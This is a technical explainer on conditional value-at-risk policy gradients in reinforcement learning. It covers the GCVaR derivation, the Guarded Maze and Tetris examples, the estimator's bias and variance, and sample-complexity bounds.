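# CVaR policy gradients: why they are noisy, why they miss success, and how to train on the tail with fewer episodes

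## CVaR, policy gradients and a maze that shows the problem

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5% of trading days or the worst 1% of car journeys. It comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. RL researchers use CVaR as a training objective when rare failures matter more than typical performance. The most common way to train for it is a policy gradient method, which runs the program many times, picks out the worst runs, and adjusts the program's parameters so that such runs go better.

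### Episodes, returns and the ordinary policy gradient

RL usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state and the reward, given the current state and action. An *episode* is one complete run through such a process, from a starting state to the end. Its *return*, $R$, is the sum of the rewards along the way. Some work discounts later rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Higher returns are better, so the bad tail is the low end. (Finance often counts losses instead, which puts the bad tail at the high end and flips most of the formulas.)

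The *policy* is the rule that picks actions. A stochastic policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$, where $\theta$ is the adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network. The return is random because both the environment and the policy's choices vary from episode to episode.

Ordinary, risk-neutral RL maximises the mean return $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. To climb this objective one needs its gradient, and at first sight that requires knowing how the environment works, because the probability of an episode $\tau$ mixes the environment's probabilities with the policy's:

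$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The way out is to differentiate the logarithm. Since $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$, the gradient of the mean is itself a mean, $\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)]$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$. What remains is

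$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,S(\tau)\right], \qquad S(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

$S(\tau)$ is the episode's *score*, the direction in parameter space that makes the episode's actions more likely. We can estimate the gradient by running $N$ episodes, multiplying each return by its score, and averaging the results. This average is the simplest form of the *policy gradient*.

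A one-step task is enough to check the formula. Suppose going left returns 10, going right returns 0, and a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of going left to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score is $1-p$ after going left and $-p$ after going right. At $p = 0.5$, half of the episodes contribute $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ and the other half contribute 0, for an average of 2.5. Differentiating the mean return $10p$ directly with respect to $\theta$ gives $10p(1-p)$, which is also 2.5.

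The scores in this example average to zero, as scores always do, because the probabilities of all episodes must keep summing to one. Subtracting any constant from the return before multiplying by the score therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This constant is called a *baseline*, and in the risk-neutral case it is used only to reduce noise. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) traces this way of estimating gradients to the likelihood-ratio method, which was already used for queues, inventories and financial engineering.

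### From the mean to the tail

Two definitions turn "the worst cases" into something one can compute. Fix a *risk level* $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the fraction of worst episodes that should count; in RL it often lies between 0.01 and 0.05. The *α-quantile* $q$ is the smallest number such that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have returns at or below it. Finance calls this number the value at risk (VaR). CVaR is then the mean return of the worst $\alpha$ fraction of episodes, and when returns vary continuously one can write it as

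$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le q\right].$$

At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. It is also the average of the quantiles at levels between 0 and $\alpha$.

A second form of CVaR looks less natural and turns out to be very useful. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced it for portfolios, as part of a technique that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. With returns in place of losses, as Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, write it, the formula is

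$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{y}\left\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y - R)^+\right]\right\},$$

where $(x)^+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Read $y$ as a candidate threshold and $(y-R)^+$ as the amount by which an episode falls short of it. Raising $y$ by a small amount gains that amount directly. It also lengthens the shortfall of every episode already below $y$, at a cost of $P(R \le y)/\alpha$ per unit. The gain exceeds the cost as long as fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes lie below $y$, so the maximum sits at the quantile. Put $y = q$ into the formula and the $q$ terms cancel, leaving the mean of the tail.

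Ten returns show the agreement in numbers: −40, −20, −5, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Their mean is −2.3. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the worst fifth consists of −40 and −20, so the quantile is −20 and CVaR is −30. The second form gives the following values for a few choices of $y$:

| $y$ | Average shortfall below $y$ | $y$ − shortfall / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0 | −40 |
| −30 | 1 | −35 |
| −20 | 2 | **−30** |
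| −5 | 5 | **−30** |
| 0 | 6.5 | −32.5 |
| 10 | 12.5 | −52.5 |

The maximum is −30, as it should be. The function is flat between −20 and −5 because exactly two of the ten returns lie below any number in that gap, so any of those numbers could be the quantile. The usual convention is to take the lowest, −20.

The conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[R \mid R \le q]$ can give the wrong CVaR when several returns tie at the quantile $q$. Suppose one return is −40 and the other nine are 0, again with $\alpha = 0.2$. The quantile is 0, so every return is at or below it, and the conditional mean is −4, the mean of all ten returns. The worst fifth consists of the −40 and one of the zeros, with a mean of −20. The maximum form also gives −20, so it is the safer definition when returns repeat. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, note that such cases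 matter in practice because so many applied models use scenarios and finite samples. Tamar and colleagues assume continuous returns in their analysis, but many RL tasks violate that assumption.

All of this describes *static* CVaR, which takes the tail average once, over the returns of whole episodes. *Dynamic* CVaR instead applies a tail average at every step to the return still to come. The best policy for the static objective may need to depend on the reward collected so far, because that reward helps determine whether the episode will fall in the tail.

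A policy that chooses, at each step, the action whose future return has the best CVaR may reach neither the static nor the dynamic optimum. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik. Most practical work keeps the static objective but, as a compromise, trains policies that respond only to the current state. Luo and Delage defend this choice as simple and point to several earlier methods that performed well with it.

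### Why anyone trains for the tail

A policy can have an excellent mean return because trouble is rare. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a driving simulation. A car must follow an erratic leader for 30 seconds, as closely as it can without a collision, and it observes the leader with a delay of 0.7 seconds. The leader picks a random manoeuvre twenty times per episode, each time with a 0.002 chance of an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes contain one. Following very closely can work well in nearly all of the other episodes, which carry nearly all of the weight in the mean.

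Their server-allocation task has the same structure. The policy adds or removes servers over a simulated hour and is penalized for both the servers it uses and the time users wait. The arrival rate suddenly doubles once every three days on average, or once in 72 episodes, and a new server takes two minutes to start. Spare capacity therefore wastes money in most episodes but helps in the few with a surge. Greenberg and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 in both tasks.

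One alternative to CVaR is to penalise the variance of the return, but Tamar and colleagues cite evidence that the mean-variance criterion underestimates the risk of rare catastrophes. Another is to maximise the quantile itself. Luo and Delage point out that a quantile is a single point of the distribution, so the returns beyond it can get arbitrarily worse without changing it. CVaR averages over those returns, so it reflects how bad they are.

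CVaR can also be a constraint instead of the objective. Many applications maximise $\mathbb{E}[R]$ subject to $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) \ge b$, where $b$ is the lowest CVaR the operator will tolerate. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) develops algorithms for this version, motivated by finance and energy markets. The two versions use mostly the same techniques, because standard penalty methods can enforce the constraint given an estimate of the CVaR gradient.

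The older financial tools do not carry over directly to RL. An investor's choice of portfolio generally doesn't affect asset prices, so their distribution stays fixed while the optimiser searches. Tamar and colleagues stress that in RL, changing the policy changes which episodes occur and how often. An RL gradient has to account for that shift, and it does so through the score.

### The Guarded Maze

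Greenberg and colleagues also designed a much smaller task, the Guarded Maze, where it is easy to tell the best policy for the mean from the best policy for the tail. The maze is an 8 × 8 square with walls and a fixed target. Each episode starts at a random point in the lower half, or in the lower-left quarter according to the paper's implementation details. At each step, the policy receives its current location and chooses left, right, up or down. The move has length 1, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. A move that would end in a wall has no effect.

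Reaching the target earns 16 points. Each of the first 32 steps subtracts one point, and later steps subtract nothing. The episode ends at the target or after 160 steps, and there is no discounting.

The short route to the target crosses a guarded zone, and a longer route avoids it. In 20% of episodes a guard is present and charges a fee for crossing. The fee is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32, so most fees are below 32 and a few are several times larger. The policy can't observe whether a guard is present.

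The crossing therefore reduces the return by $0.2 \times 32 = 6.4$ points on average. Greenberg and colleagues laid out the walls so that the long path's extra steps reduce it by more than that, so the short path has the best mean return. The long path is best for the worst 5% of episodes, which is their target risk level in this task.

On the short path, 20% of episodes have a guard, so the worst 5% of all episodes are the quarter of those with the highest fees. An exponential fee with mean 32 exceeds $32 \ln 4 \approx 44.4$ points a quarter of the time. Once an exponential fee passes any level, its expected excess over that level is still the full mean of 32, so the average fee in the tail is about 76.4 points. The number of steps varies with the starting point and the noise, but we ignore this variation and use round figures of 6 steps for the short path and 14 for the long one. We also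 compare a third behaviour, which is to wander without ever reaching the target or the guard.

| Behaviour | Mean return | 5% quantile | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path (6 steps) | 3.6 | −34.4 | −66.4 |
| Long path (14 steps) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Never reaching target or guard | −32 | −32 | −32 |

The CVaR ranking of the two paths does not depend on the illustrative step counts. Any route that reaches the target and avoids the guard returns at least $16 - 32 = -16$ in every episode, while the short path's tail would average about −60 even if the walk took no steps.

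In this calculation, the long path lowers the mean return by less than two points and raises the CVaR by 68. It has the higher CVaR at every risk level $\alpha$ below 0.8. When $\alpha$ is above 0.2, the tail contains every guarded episode, so the CVaR of the short path is $10 - 6.4/\alpha$, which reaches the long path's 2 at $\alpha = 0.8$.

Wandering for 160 steps (the bottom row) has by far the worst average return, yet its 5% CVaR is less than half as bad as the short path's. The quantiles are close, at −34.4 for the short path and −32 for wandering, because a quantile does not depend on how large the fees get beyond the threshold. Every episode spent wandering has a return of exactly −32 whatever route it takes, so a batch with many such episodes has many tied returns.

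## Computing the CVaR gradient from a batch of episodes

The ordinary policy gradient averages return times score over a batch. The CVaR gradient replaces the return $R$ in this average with $R - q$ for episodes whose return is below the α-quantile $q$, and with zero for episodes above it. This result follows in a few lines from differentiating the maximum form of CVaR.

### Deriving the weights

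Write the expression inside the maximum as a function of the policy parameters and the candidate threshold:

$$G(\theta, y) = y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[(y - R)^+\right].$$

CVaR is the value of $G$ at the best threshold, which is the quantile, so $\text{CVaR}_\alpha = G(\theta, q(\theta))$. A change in $\theta$ affects this value in two ways: it changes how often each episode occurs, and it moves the quantile. The chain rule gives a term for each:

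$$\nabla_\theta \text{CVaR}_\alpha = \nabla_\theta G(\theta, y)\Big|_{y=q} + \frac{\partial G}{\partial y}\Big|_{y=q}\,\nabla_\theta q.$$

The second term is zero, because the derivative of $G$ with respect to $y$ is $1 - P(R \le y)/\alpha$, and $P(R \le q) = \alpha$ at the quantile $q$. We therefore don't need to know how the quantile changes with the parameters of the neural network, which is unknown. This is a case of the envelope theorem, which lets us differentiate a maximum while holding the maximising variable fixed. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses the theorem in the same way, with costs instead of returns. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) applies it to a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

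With the threshold held at $q$, the shortfall $(q-R)^+$ is just a number attached to each episode. The logarithm trick then works exactly as it did for the mean return:

$$\nabla_\theta \text{CVaR}_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(q-R)^+\,S(\tau)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R-q)\,S(\tau) \mid R \le q\right].$$

The last step holds because the tail has probability $\alpha$, so dividing by $\alpha$ turns an average over all episodes into an average over tail episodes.

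The weights also make sense without calculus. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and $q = -4$, and a small policy change moves 1% of the probability from episodes that return −32 to episodes that return 10. The worst fifth now includes another 1% from its edge, where episodes return about −4. The sum over the tail improves by $0.01 \times 28$, so CVaR rises by $0.28/0.2 = 1.4$. If the same 1% had gone to episodes that return 1,000, CVaR would still have risen by 1.4. The benefit of avoiding a bad episode is its distance below the quantile, however far above the quantile its replacement is.

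*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) describes CVaR policy gradients as discarding every episode outside the worst $\alpha$ fraction. This is a fair description, since those episodes get zero weight in the batch. The zero weight comes from the $(q-R)^+$ term in the objective, which doesn't change when a return already above $q$ increases. A baseline can shift all the weights in the batch by the same amount, but an episode just above the quantile still gets the same weight as one far above it.

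### Why the formula subtracts the quantile

Averaging $R\,S(\tau)$ over the tail without $q$, by analogy with the ordinary policy gradient, gives the wrong gradient even with unlimited data. Scores generally don't average to zero over the tail alone, as they do over all episodes, so the constant subtracted from $R$ changes the expected result.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Policy Gradients Beyond Expectations*, an early version of *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derive the formula differently, in a way that shows where the $-q$ comes from. They write CVaR as an integral of the returns up to $q$ and differentiate it with the Leibniz rule, which adds a term for the moving upper limit. The tail must always contain probability $\alpha$, so if a policy change removes some of it, the limit has to move up until the tail contains $\alpha$ again. The extra term accounts for the probability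 that enters, which has return $q$.

Their appendix shows that the gradient estimate can have the wrong sign without the subtraction. Let the return be normally distributed with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, and let $\alpha = 0.5$. Raising $\theta$ raises every return by the same amount, so the true CVaR gradient is 1. The average of $R\,S(\tau)$ over the tail is $1 - \theta\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $1 - 0.8\theta$. At $\theta = 5$ this is roughly −3, which has the wrong sign and three times the right size. (The appendix mistakenly prints a plus sign in this expression; the reversal happens at large positive $\theta$.) The sign is wrong because nearly all returns are positive at $\theta = 5$, even the bad ones, so the naive rule makes the worst episodes more likely.

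Tamar and colleagues point out that earlier CVaR gradient formulas, by Scaillet and by Hong and Liu, don't apply to RL because they assume that the parameters don't affect the probability of any outcome.

### GCVaR

To use the formula one replaces the expectation with a batch average and the unknown quantile with an estimate. Tamar and colleagues call the resulting estimator GCVaR. One update goes as follows:

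1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy, and record each return $R_i$ and score $S_i$.
2. Sort the returns from worst to best and take the one in position $\lceil \alpha N \rceil$ as the estimated quantile $\hat q$.
3. Give each episode with $R_i \le \hat q$ the weight $(R_i - \hat q)/(\alpha N)$, and every other episode the weight 0.
4. Multiply each score by its weight and add up the results:
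$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_{R_i \le \hat q}\,(R_i - \hat q)\,S_i.$$
5. Move the parameters a small step in the direction $\hat g$, then start again with new episodes.

Here $\mathbf{1}_{R_i \le \hat q}$ is 1 when $R_i \le \hat q$ and 0 otherwise. Tamar and colleagues use the name GCVaR only for steps 2 to 4 and call the full training loop CVaRSGD. Later papers, including the one by Greenberg and colleagues, call the whole algorithm GCVaR, and we do the same.

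In a batch of 20 episodes with $\alpha = 0.2$, the tail is the four worst episodes. If their returns are −32, −20, −12 and −4, and the next-worst return is 0, then the estimated quantile is −4 and the estimated CVaR is $-68/4 = -17$.

| Return | $R - \hat q$ | Weight on the score |
|---|---|---|
| −32 | −28 | −7 |
| −20 | −16 | −4 |
| −12 | −8 | −2 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 |
| The other 16 episodes | not used | 0 |

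The episode at the quantile has weight zero because its distance from the quantile is zero, so only three of the four tail episodes in the batch of 20 contribute to the update. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the tail of a 20-episode batch is a single episode. That episode is the estimated quantile, so the gradient is zero whatever the returns are. A batch therefore needs more than $1/\alpha$ episodes to produce any update, which means more than 100 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

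All three non-zero weights are negative, so the update only pushes the parameters away from the actions in those episodes. Other actions still become more likely, because the probabilities must sum to one. Suppose that a policy chooses among three actions with a softmax, which turns a numerical preference for each action into a probability, and that the current probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An episode with weight −7 took the first action. It contributes −2.8 to the update for the first preference, +2.1 for the second and +0.7 for the third. The second action gets three times the increase of the third because it was already three times as likely. The update would be the same even if the third action were the one that leads to high returns.

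The weight −7 also applies to every action in the worst episode, including any sensible ones before the mistake. Ordinary policy gradient methods usually multiply each action's score by only the rewards that come after it. The CVaR gradient can't directly do the same, because the whole return determines whether the episode is in the tail and how far below the quantile it lies. Mead and colleagues regard this as one reason the plain estimator performs poorly in practice. The other reason they give is that it lacks a state-value baseline, which subtracts the return expected from each state.

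### What the derivation assumes

Tamar and colleagues prove their results assuming that the return is bounded and continuously distributed, so that no single value has positive probability. They also assume that the quantile and CVaR have well-defined, bounded gradients with respect to $\theta$, and that the score is bounded. Finally, for any given sequence of states and actions, the combinations of rewards that put the episode in the tail must form a finite number of connected pieces, each with positive volume.

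Most of these assumptions are mild. A softmax policy with bounded features has bounded scores, and a smooth reward distribution often satisfies the rest. Continuity is the exception, because the derivation above needs $P(R \le q)$ to equal $\alpha$ exactly at the quantile $q$, which fails if a large group of episodes ties there.

Tamar and colleagues consider this unimportant in practice. They suggest adding arbitrarily small smooth noise to the total reward, which would make the theory apply to discrete returns, and they report no problems in an experiment with discrete rewards. Greenberg and colleagues disagree, because a wide enough tie among the worst returns makes every weight zero. The noise would not help much in that case, because the weights it creates are tiny and unrelated to what the policy did, even though it restores continuity.

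### The error from estimating the quantile

The batch supplies only an estimate $\hat q$ of the quantile. Tangri and Calliess note that the maximum form is flat at the quantile, so a small error in $\hat q$ hardly changes the estimated CVaR, entering only at second order. The weights in the gradient, however, change directly with $\hat q$. In the batch of 20, every threshold between −4 and 0 gives the same CVaR of −17, but moving the threshold from −4 to 0 changes the four weights from −7, −4, −2 and 0 to −8, −5, −3 and −1.

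As a result the gradient estimate is biased, meaning that its average over many batches differs from the true gradient. Tamar and colleagues show that the bias vanishes as $N$ grows and that it is at most of order $N^{-1/2}$. Their proof bounds most of it by the average absolute error of the quantile estimate, multiplied by the largest possible score and divided by $\alpha$. The quantile error shrinks like

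$$\frac{1}{f(q)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N}},$$

where $f(q)$ is the density of returns at the quantile. The quantile is therefore hard to locate when few returns lie near it, and halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) still relies on the same estimator and the same bound, in an algorithm that penalises the gap between the mean and CVaR.

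The bound is probably pessimistic for many tasks. It uses absolute errors, so overestimates and underestimates of the quantile can't cancel, although they partly do in reality. A simple case with an exact answer gives a sense of the size. Let the return be minus an exponentially distributed loss with mean $\theta$, much like the guard's fee in the maze. (The loss is unbounded, so this is slightly outside the theory.) At $\theta = 1$ the true CVaR gradient is $-(1 + \ln(1/\alpha))$, or −4.00 at $\alpha = 0.05$. The average GCVaR estimate works out as follows:

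| Episodes per batch | Tail episodes | Average estimate | Shortfall in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 5 | −3.28 | 18% |
| 400 | 20 | −3.82 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | −3.93 | 2% |

With 100 or more episodes, the bias here falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, faster than the bound requires. Most of it arises because only $k-1$ of the $k$ tail episodes have non-zero weights, but the formula still divides by $k$. This shrinks the average update by a factor of $(k-1)/k$, which a slightly larger step size would correct. We therefore suspect that bias is a minor concern once the tail holds a few dozen episodes, and that the noise in individual batches matters more.

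*Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* estimates the quantile without sorting. It uses stochastic approximation, which keeps a running estimate and corrects it as samples come in. The correction, which comes from the maximum form, raises the threshold by a small step $\epsilon$ after an episode whose return is above it and lowers it by $\epsilon(1/\alpha - 1)$ after one whose return is below it. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the downward move is 19 times the upward one, so the threshold settles where about one episode in 20 falls below it. The running estimate draws on many batches, but it lags when the policy changes quickly.

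### What the convergence theorem promises

Tamar and colleagues also prove that the full training loop converges under the assumptions above and a few further conditions. The step sizes $\epsilon_i$ must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The loop must keep the parameters inside a bounded region. The biases of the successive gradient estimates, each multiplied by its step size, must have a finite sum.

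The last condition requires the batch size to grow without limit, because a fixed batch leaves a fixed bias. Tamar and colleagues say the growth can be very slow, for example $(\log i)^4$ episodes in batch $i$ with $\epsilon_i = 1/i$. With natural logarithms, that is about 2,300 episodes at the thousandth update and 7,200 at the ten-thousandth. Practitioners generally fix the batch size, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their training.

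Even when every condition holds, the guarantee is local. The parameters approach points where the CVaR gradient is zero and small disturbances die out, or similar points on the edge of the allowed region. Such a point could be worse than the best available policy. In a maze, for example, training could converge to a policy that keeps taking a bad route.

The theorem also gives no convergence rate. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) gives one, but for a dynamic risk measure, not for static CVaR, and its guarantee also covers only stationary points. One constant in the bound grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so convergence is slower for more risk-averse objectives.

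### The Tetris experiment

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris with the standard 10 × 20 board and seven shapes. They changed the scoring to reward risk, giving 1, 4, 8 or 16 points for clearing one, two, three or four lines at once. Clearing four lines together therefore earns four times as much as clearing them separately, but waiting to do so means letting the board fill up. Each game lasts at most 1,000 steps.

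The policy was a softmax over board features from earlier Tetris research. Tamar and colleagues first ran several iterations of the ordinary policy gradient to get a reasonable starting point. From there they trained one policy with GCVaR, using $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1,000 games per batch, so each update had a tail of about 50 games. They trained another with the ordinary policy gradient, using the average return as its baseline. Both runs continued until they had approximately converged, and each final policy played 10,000 games.

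The GCVaR policy ended with a higher CVaR and a lower mean than the ordinary policy, and its histogram of scores had a thinner left tail. The two policies' parameters differed most on wells, which are columns of empty cells with filled cells on both sides. A deep well allows a large clearance if the right piece arrives, but the board rises dangerously if it doesn't. The GCVaR policy avoided creating wells more strongly than the ordinary policy did, as a risk-averse player should.

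This is good evidence that the estimator can steer a policy towards a better tail in a large problem, and that the change can be interpretable. The size of the gain is less clear, because Tamar and colleagues present the results as curves and a histogram without giving a figure for it. Both policies could already play Tetris before GCVaR was switched on, so the experiment doesn't show whether GCVaR can learn a task from scratch.

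## Measuring the noise in the gradient and choosing a baseline

The GCVaR estimate changes from batch to batch because only about $\alpha N$ of the $N$ episodes contribute to it. This noise depends on the risk level $\alpha$, the batch size $N$ and how much the tail episodes differ.

### The variance formula

Suppose for now that we know the quantile $q$ exactly. GCVaR then averages $N$ independent contributions, one per episode:

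$$X = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}_{R \le q}\,(R-q)\,S.$$

The mean of $X$ is the true gradient $g$. Let $m$ be the mean squared size of $(R-q)\,S$ within the tail:

$$m = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|(R-q)\,S\|^2 \mid R \le q\,\right].$$

Only a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have a non-zero $X$, and squaring $X$ produces a factor of $1/\alpha^2$, so the mean squared size of $X$ is $\alpha \times m/\alpha^2 = m/\alpha$. Subtracting the squared mean and dividing by $N$ gives the variance of the batch estimate:

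$$\text{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{m/\alpha - g^2}{N}.$$

Here $g^2$ is the squared length of the gradient, and the variance adds up over all the parameters.

If a sampler produced only tail episodes, each episode would contribute $(R-q)\,S$, without the division by $\alpha$, and the variance would be $(m-g^2)/N$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $m = 4g^2$, the variance is $79g^2/N$ under ordinary sampling and $3g^2/N$ under tail sampling, so ordinary sampling needs about 26 times as many episodes for the same accuracy.

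Greenberg and colleagues prove the general version as their Proposition 1: sampling directly from the tail reduces the variance by a factor of at least $1/\alpha$, or 20 in this example. Their proof uses importance weights, which correct for sampling episodes with different probabilities than ordinary sampling would. Every tail episode is $1/\alpha$ times as likely under the tail sampler, so its weight is always $\alpha$. The variance involves the squared weight, $\alpha^2$, and rewriting the expectation under ordinary sampling cancels one factor of $\alpha$ and leaves the other. The proposition assumes a negligible error in the quantile and a perfect tail sampler, so real samplers can only approach this result.

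The exact factor exceeds $1/\alpha$ because ordinary sampling has two sources of noise:

$$\frac{m}{\alpha} - g^2 = \frac{m - g^2}{\alpha} + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,g^2}{\alpha}.$$

In the example, this splits 79 into 60 and 19. The 60 comes from having one-twentieth as many useful episodes. The 19 arises because the number of tail episodes varies from batch to batch when the threshold is fixed.

In practice the threshold comes from the batch, which fixes the number of tail episodes at $\lceil \alpha N \rceil$ and makes the threshold fluctuate instead. In the exponential-loss example used earlier to calculate the bias, $m$ is about $3.5g^2$, so a ratio of 4 is realistic for a problem with one parameter. With 400 episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, a known quantile would give the estimate a standard deviation of 1.66, against a true gradient of −4.00. Estimating the quantile from the batch lowers the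 standard deviation to 1.40, because it removes most of the noise in the count. The formula somewhat overestimates the noise here, but its order of magnitude is right.

The ratio $m/g^2$ is usually much larger for a neural network. An episode's score is a sum over its steps, and the terms at different steps are uncorrelated, so the score's mean squared size tends to grow with the length of the episode. Most of those steps may not have affected the bad outcome. With $m = 400g^2$, the advantage of tail sampling is almost exactly $1/\alpha$, but both kinds of sampling are far noisier than in the example with $m = 4g^2$.

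### Choosing a batch size

Dividing the variance by $g^2$ gives the *relative variance*, $(m/(\alpha g^2) - 1)/N$. Its square root is the typical size of the noise as a fraction of the gradient. The table uses the simplification $m = 4g^2$ at every risk level.

| Risk level $\alpha$ | Tail episodes when $N = 400$ | Noise relative to gradient when $N = 400$ | $N$ needed for 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
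| 1 | 400 | 9% | 48 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 22% | 304 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 44% | 1,264 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 100% | 6,384 |

Greenberg and colleagues train with $N = 400$ in all three tasks. That leaves GCVaR with 20 tail episodes in the Guarded Maze, where $\alpha = 0.05$, and only four in the driving and server tasks, where $\alpha = 0.01$. One of those four sets the threshold and so has zero weight, which means each update depends on three episodes. In the exponential example with $N = 400$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the gradient estimate has a mean of −4.30 and a standard deviation of 3.49, while the true gradient is −5.61.

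Training can still work when the noise is as large as the gradient, because with small steps the errors of successive batches partly cancel. The total number of episodes therefore matters more than how we divide them into batches. Batch size does matter when a batch has only a few tail episodes, because one of them always has zero weight. We would want at least 20 tail episodes per batch, which means 400 episodes at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 2,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$. If the updates were still erratic, we would then use smaller steps.

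With a fixed simulation budget, larger batches mean fewer updates. In their comparisons, Mead and colleagues gave each tail-only method either large batches or frequent updates, whichever worked better. In their car-navigation task with $\alpha = 0.05$, plain CVaR policy gradients got 66 updates of 6,000 steps each, while a method that trains on every episode got 400 updates of 1,000 steps each. Episodes in this task last at most 32 steps, so 6,000 steps contain at least 187 episodes, about 9 of them in the tail.

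One can also measure the noise directly. Run two independent batches with the same policy, and compute gradients $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$. Their dot product is $g^2$ on average, apart from the bias in the quantile, and their squared difference is twice the variance on average. This gives the estimate

$$\text{relative variance} \approx \frac{\|\hat g_1 - \hat g_2\|^2}{2\,\hat g_1 \cdot \hat g_2}.$$

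The dot product is noisy, so it is best to average the numerator and the denominator separately over several pairs of batches. A quicker check is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a policy with many parameters, it is roughly $1/(1+v)$, where $v$ is the relative variance, so a relative variance of 0.2 gives about 0.83 and one of 20 gives about 0.05. Tangri and Calliess cite work in which Ilyas and colleagues identify a collapse in the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients as a cause of failed policy gradient training.

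A steady estimate of CVaR doesn't show that the gradient is accurate. Tangri and Calliess give an example with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the tail shrinks, all the costs in it approach 1, so a few samples are enough to estimate their average accurately, but the relative variance of the gradient still grows like $1/\alpha$.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable

In the worst case, no algorithm that learns from ordinary episodes can avoid the factor of $1/\alpha$. This follows from lower bounds on *regret*, which is how far the policy used in each episode falls short of the best achievable CVaR, summed over the $K$ episodes of learning.

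*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves that for any algorithm there is a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1 on which the regret over $K$ episodes is at least of order $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$. The average shortfall per episode is then at least of order $\sqrt{SA/(\alpha K)}$, so reducing it to $\delta$ takes at least on the order of $SA/(\alpha\delta^2)$ episodes. This bound is 20 times as large at $\alpha = 0.05$ as at $\alpha = 1$.

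A choice between two actions shows where the $1/\alpha$ comes from. Suppose each action returns 0 with a small probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. As long as $p \le \alpha$, the CVaR is $1 - p/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, an action that fails 5% of the time has a CVaR of 0, and one that fails 4.5% of the time has a CVaR of 0.1. If we try to tell them apart by counting failures, we need about 1,900 episodes just to bring the standard error of the observed failure rate down to the difference between the two rates. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the same CVaR gap of 0.1 corresponds to failure rates of 1% and 0.9%, and the number of episodes rises to 9,900.

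Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when returns are continuous. Without continuity, they could prove only a regret bound of order $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1/\alpha}$. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, shows that the same algorithm achieves the better rate for any returns, including returns with many ties.

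In Chen's argument, the algorithm picks a threshold $b$ before each episode to maximise $b - V(b)/\alpha$, where $V(b)$ is its optimistic estimate of the average shortfall below $b$. No return is negative, so a threshold of 0 always scores 0, and the chosen threshold must score at least 0. Therefore $V(b) \le \alpha b \le \alpha$. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is no larger than its mean and is also at most $\alpha$, apart from estimation error. Ties at the threshold don't affect the bound, because an episode exactly at the threshold has a shortfall of zero.

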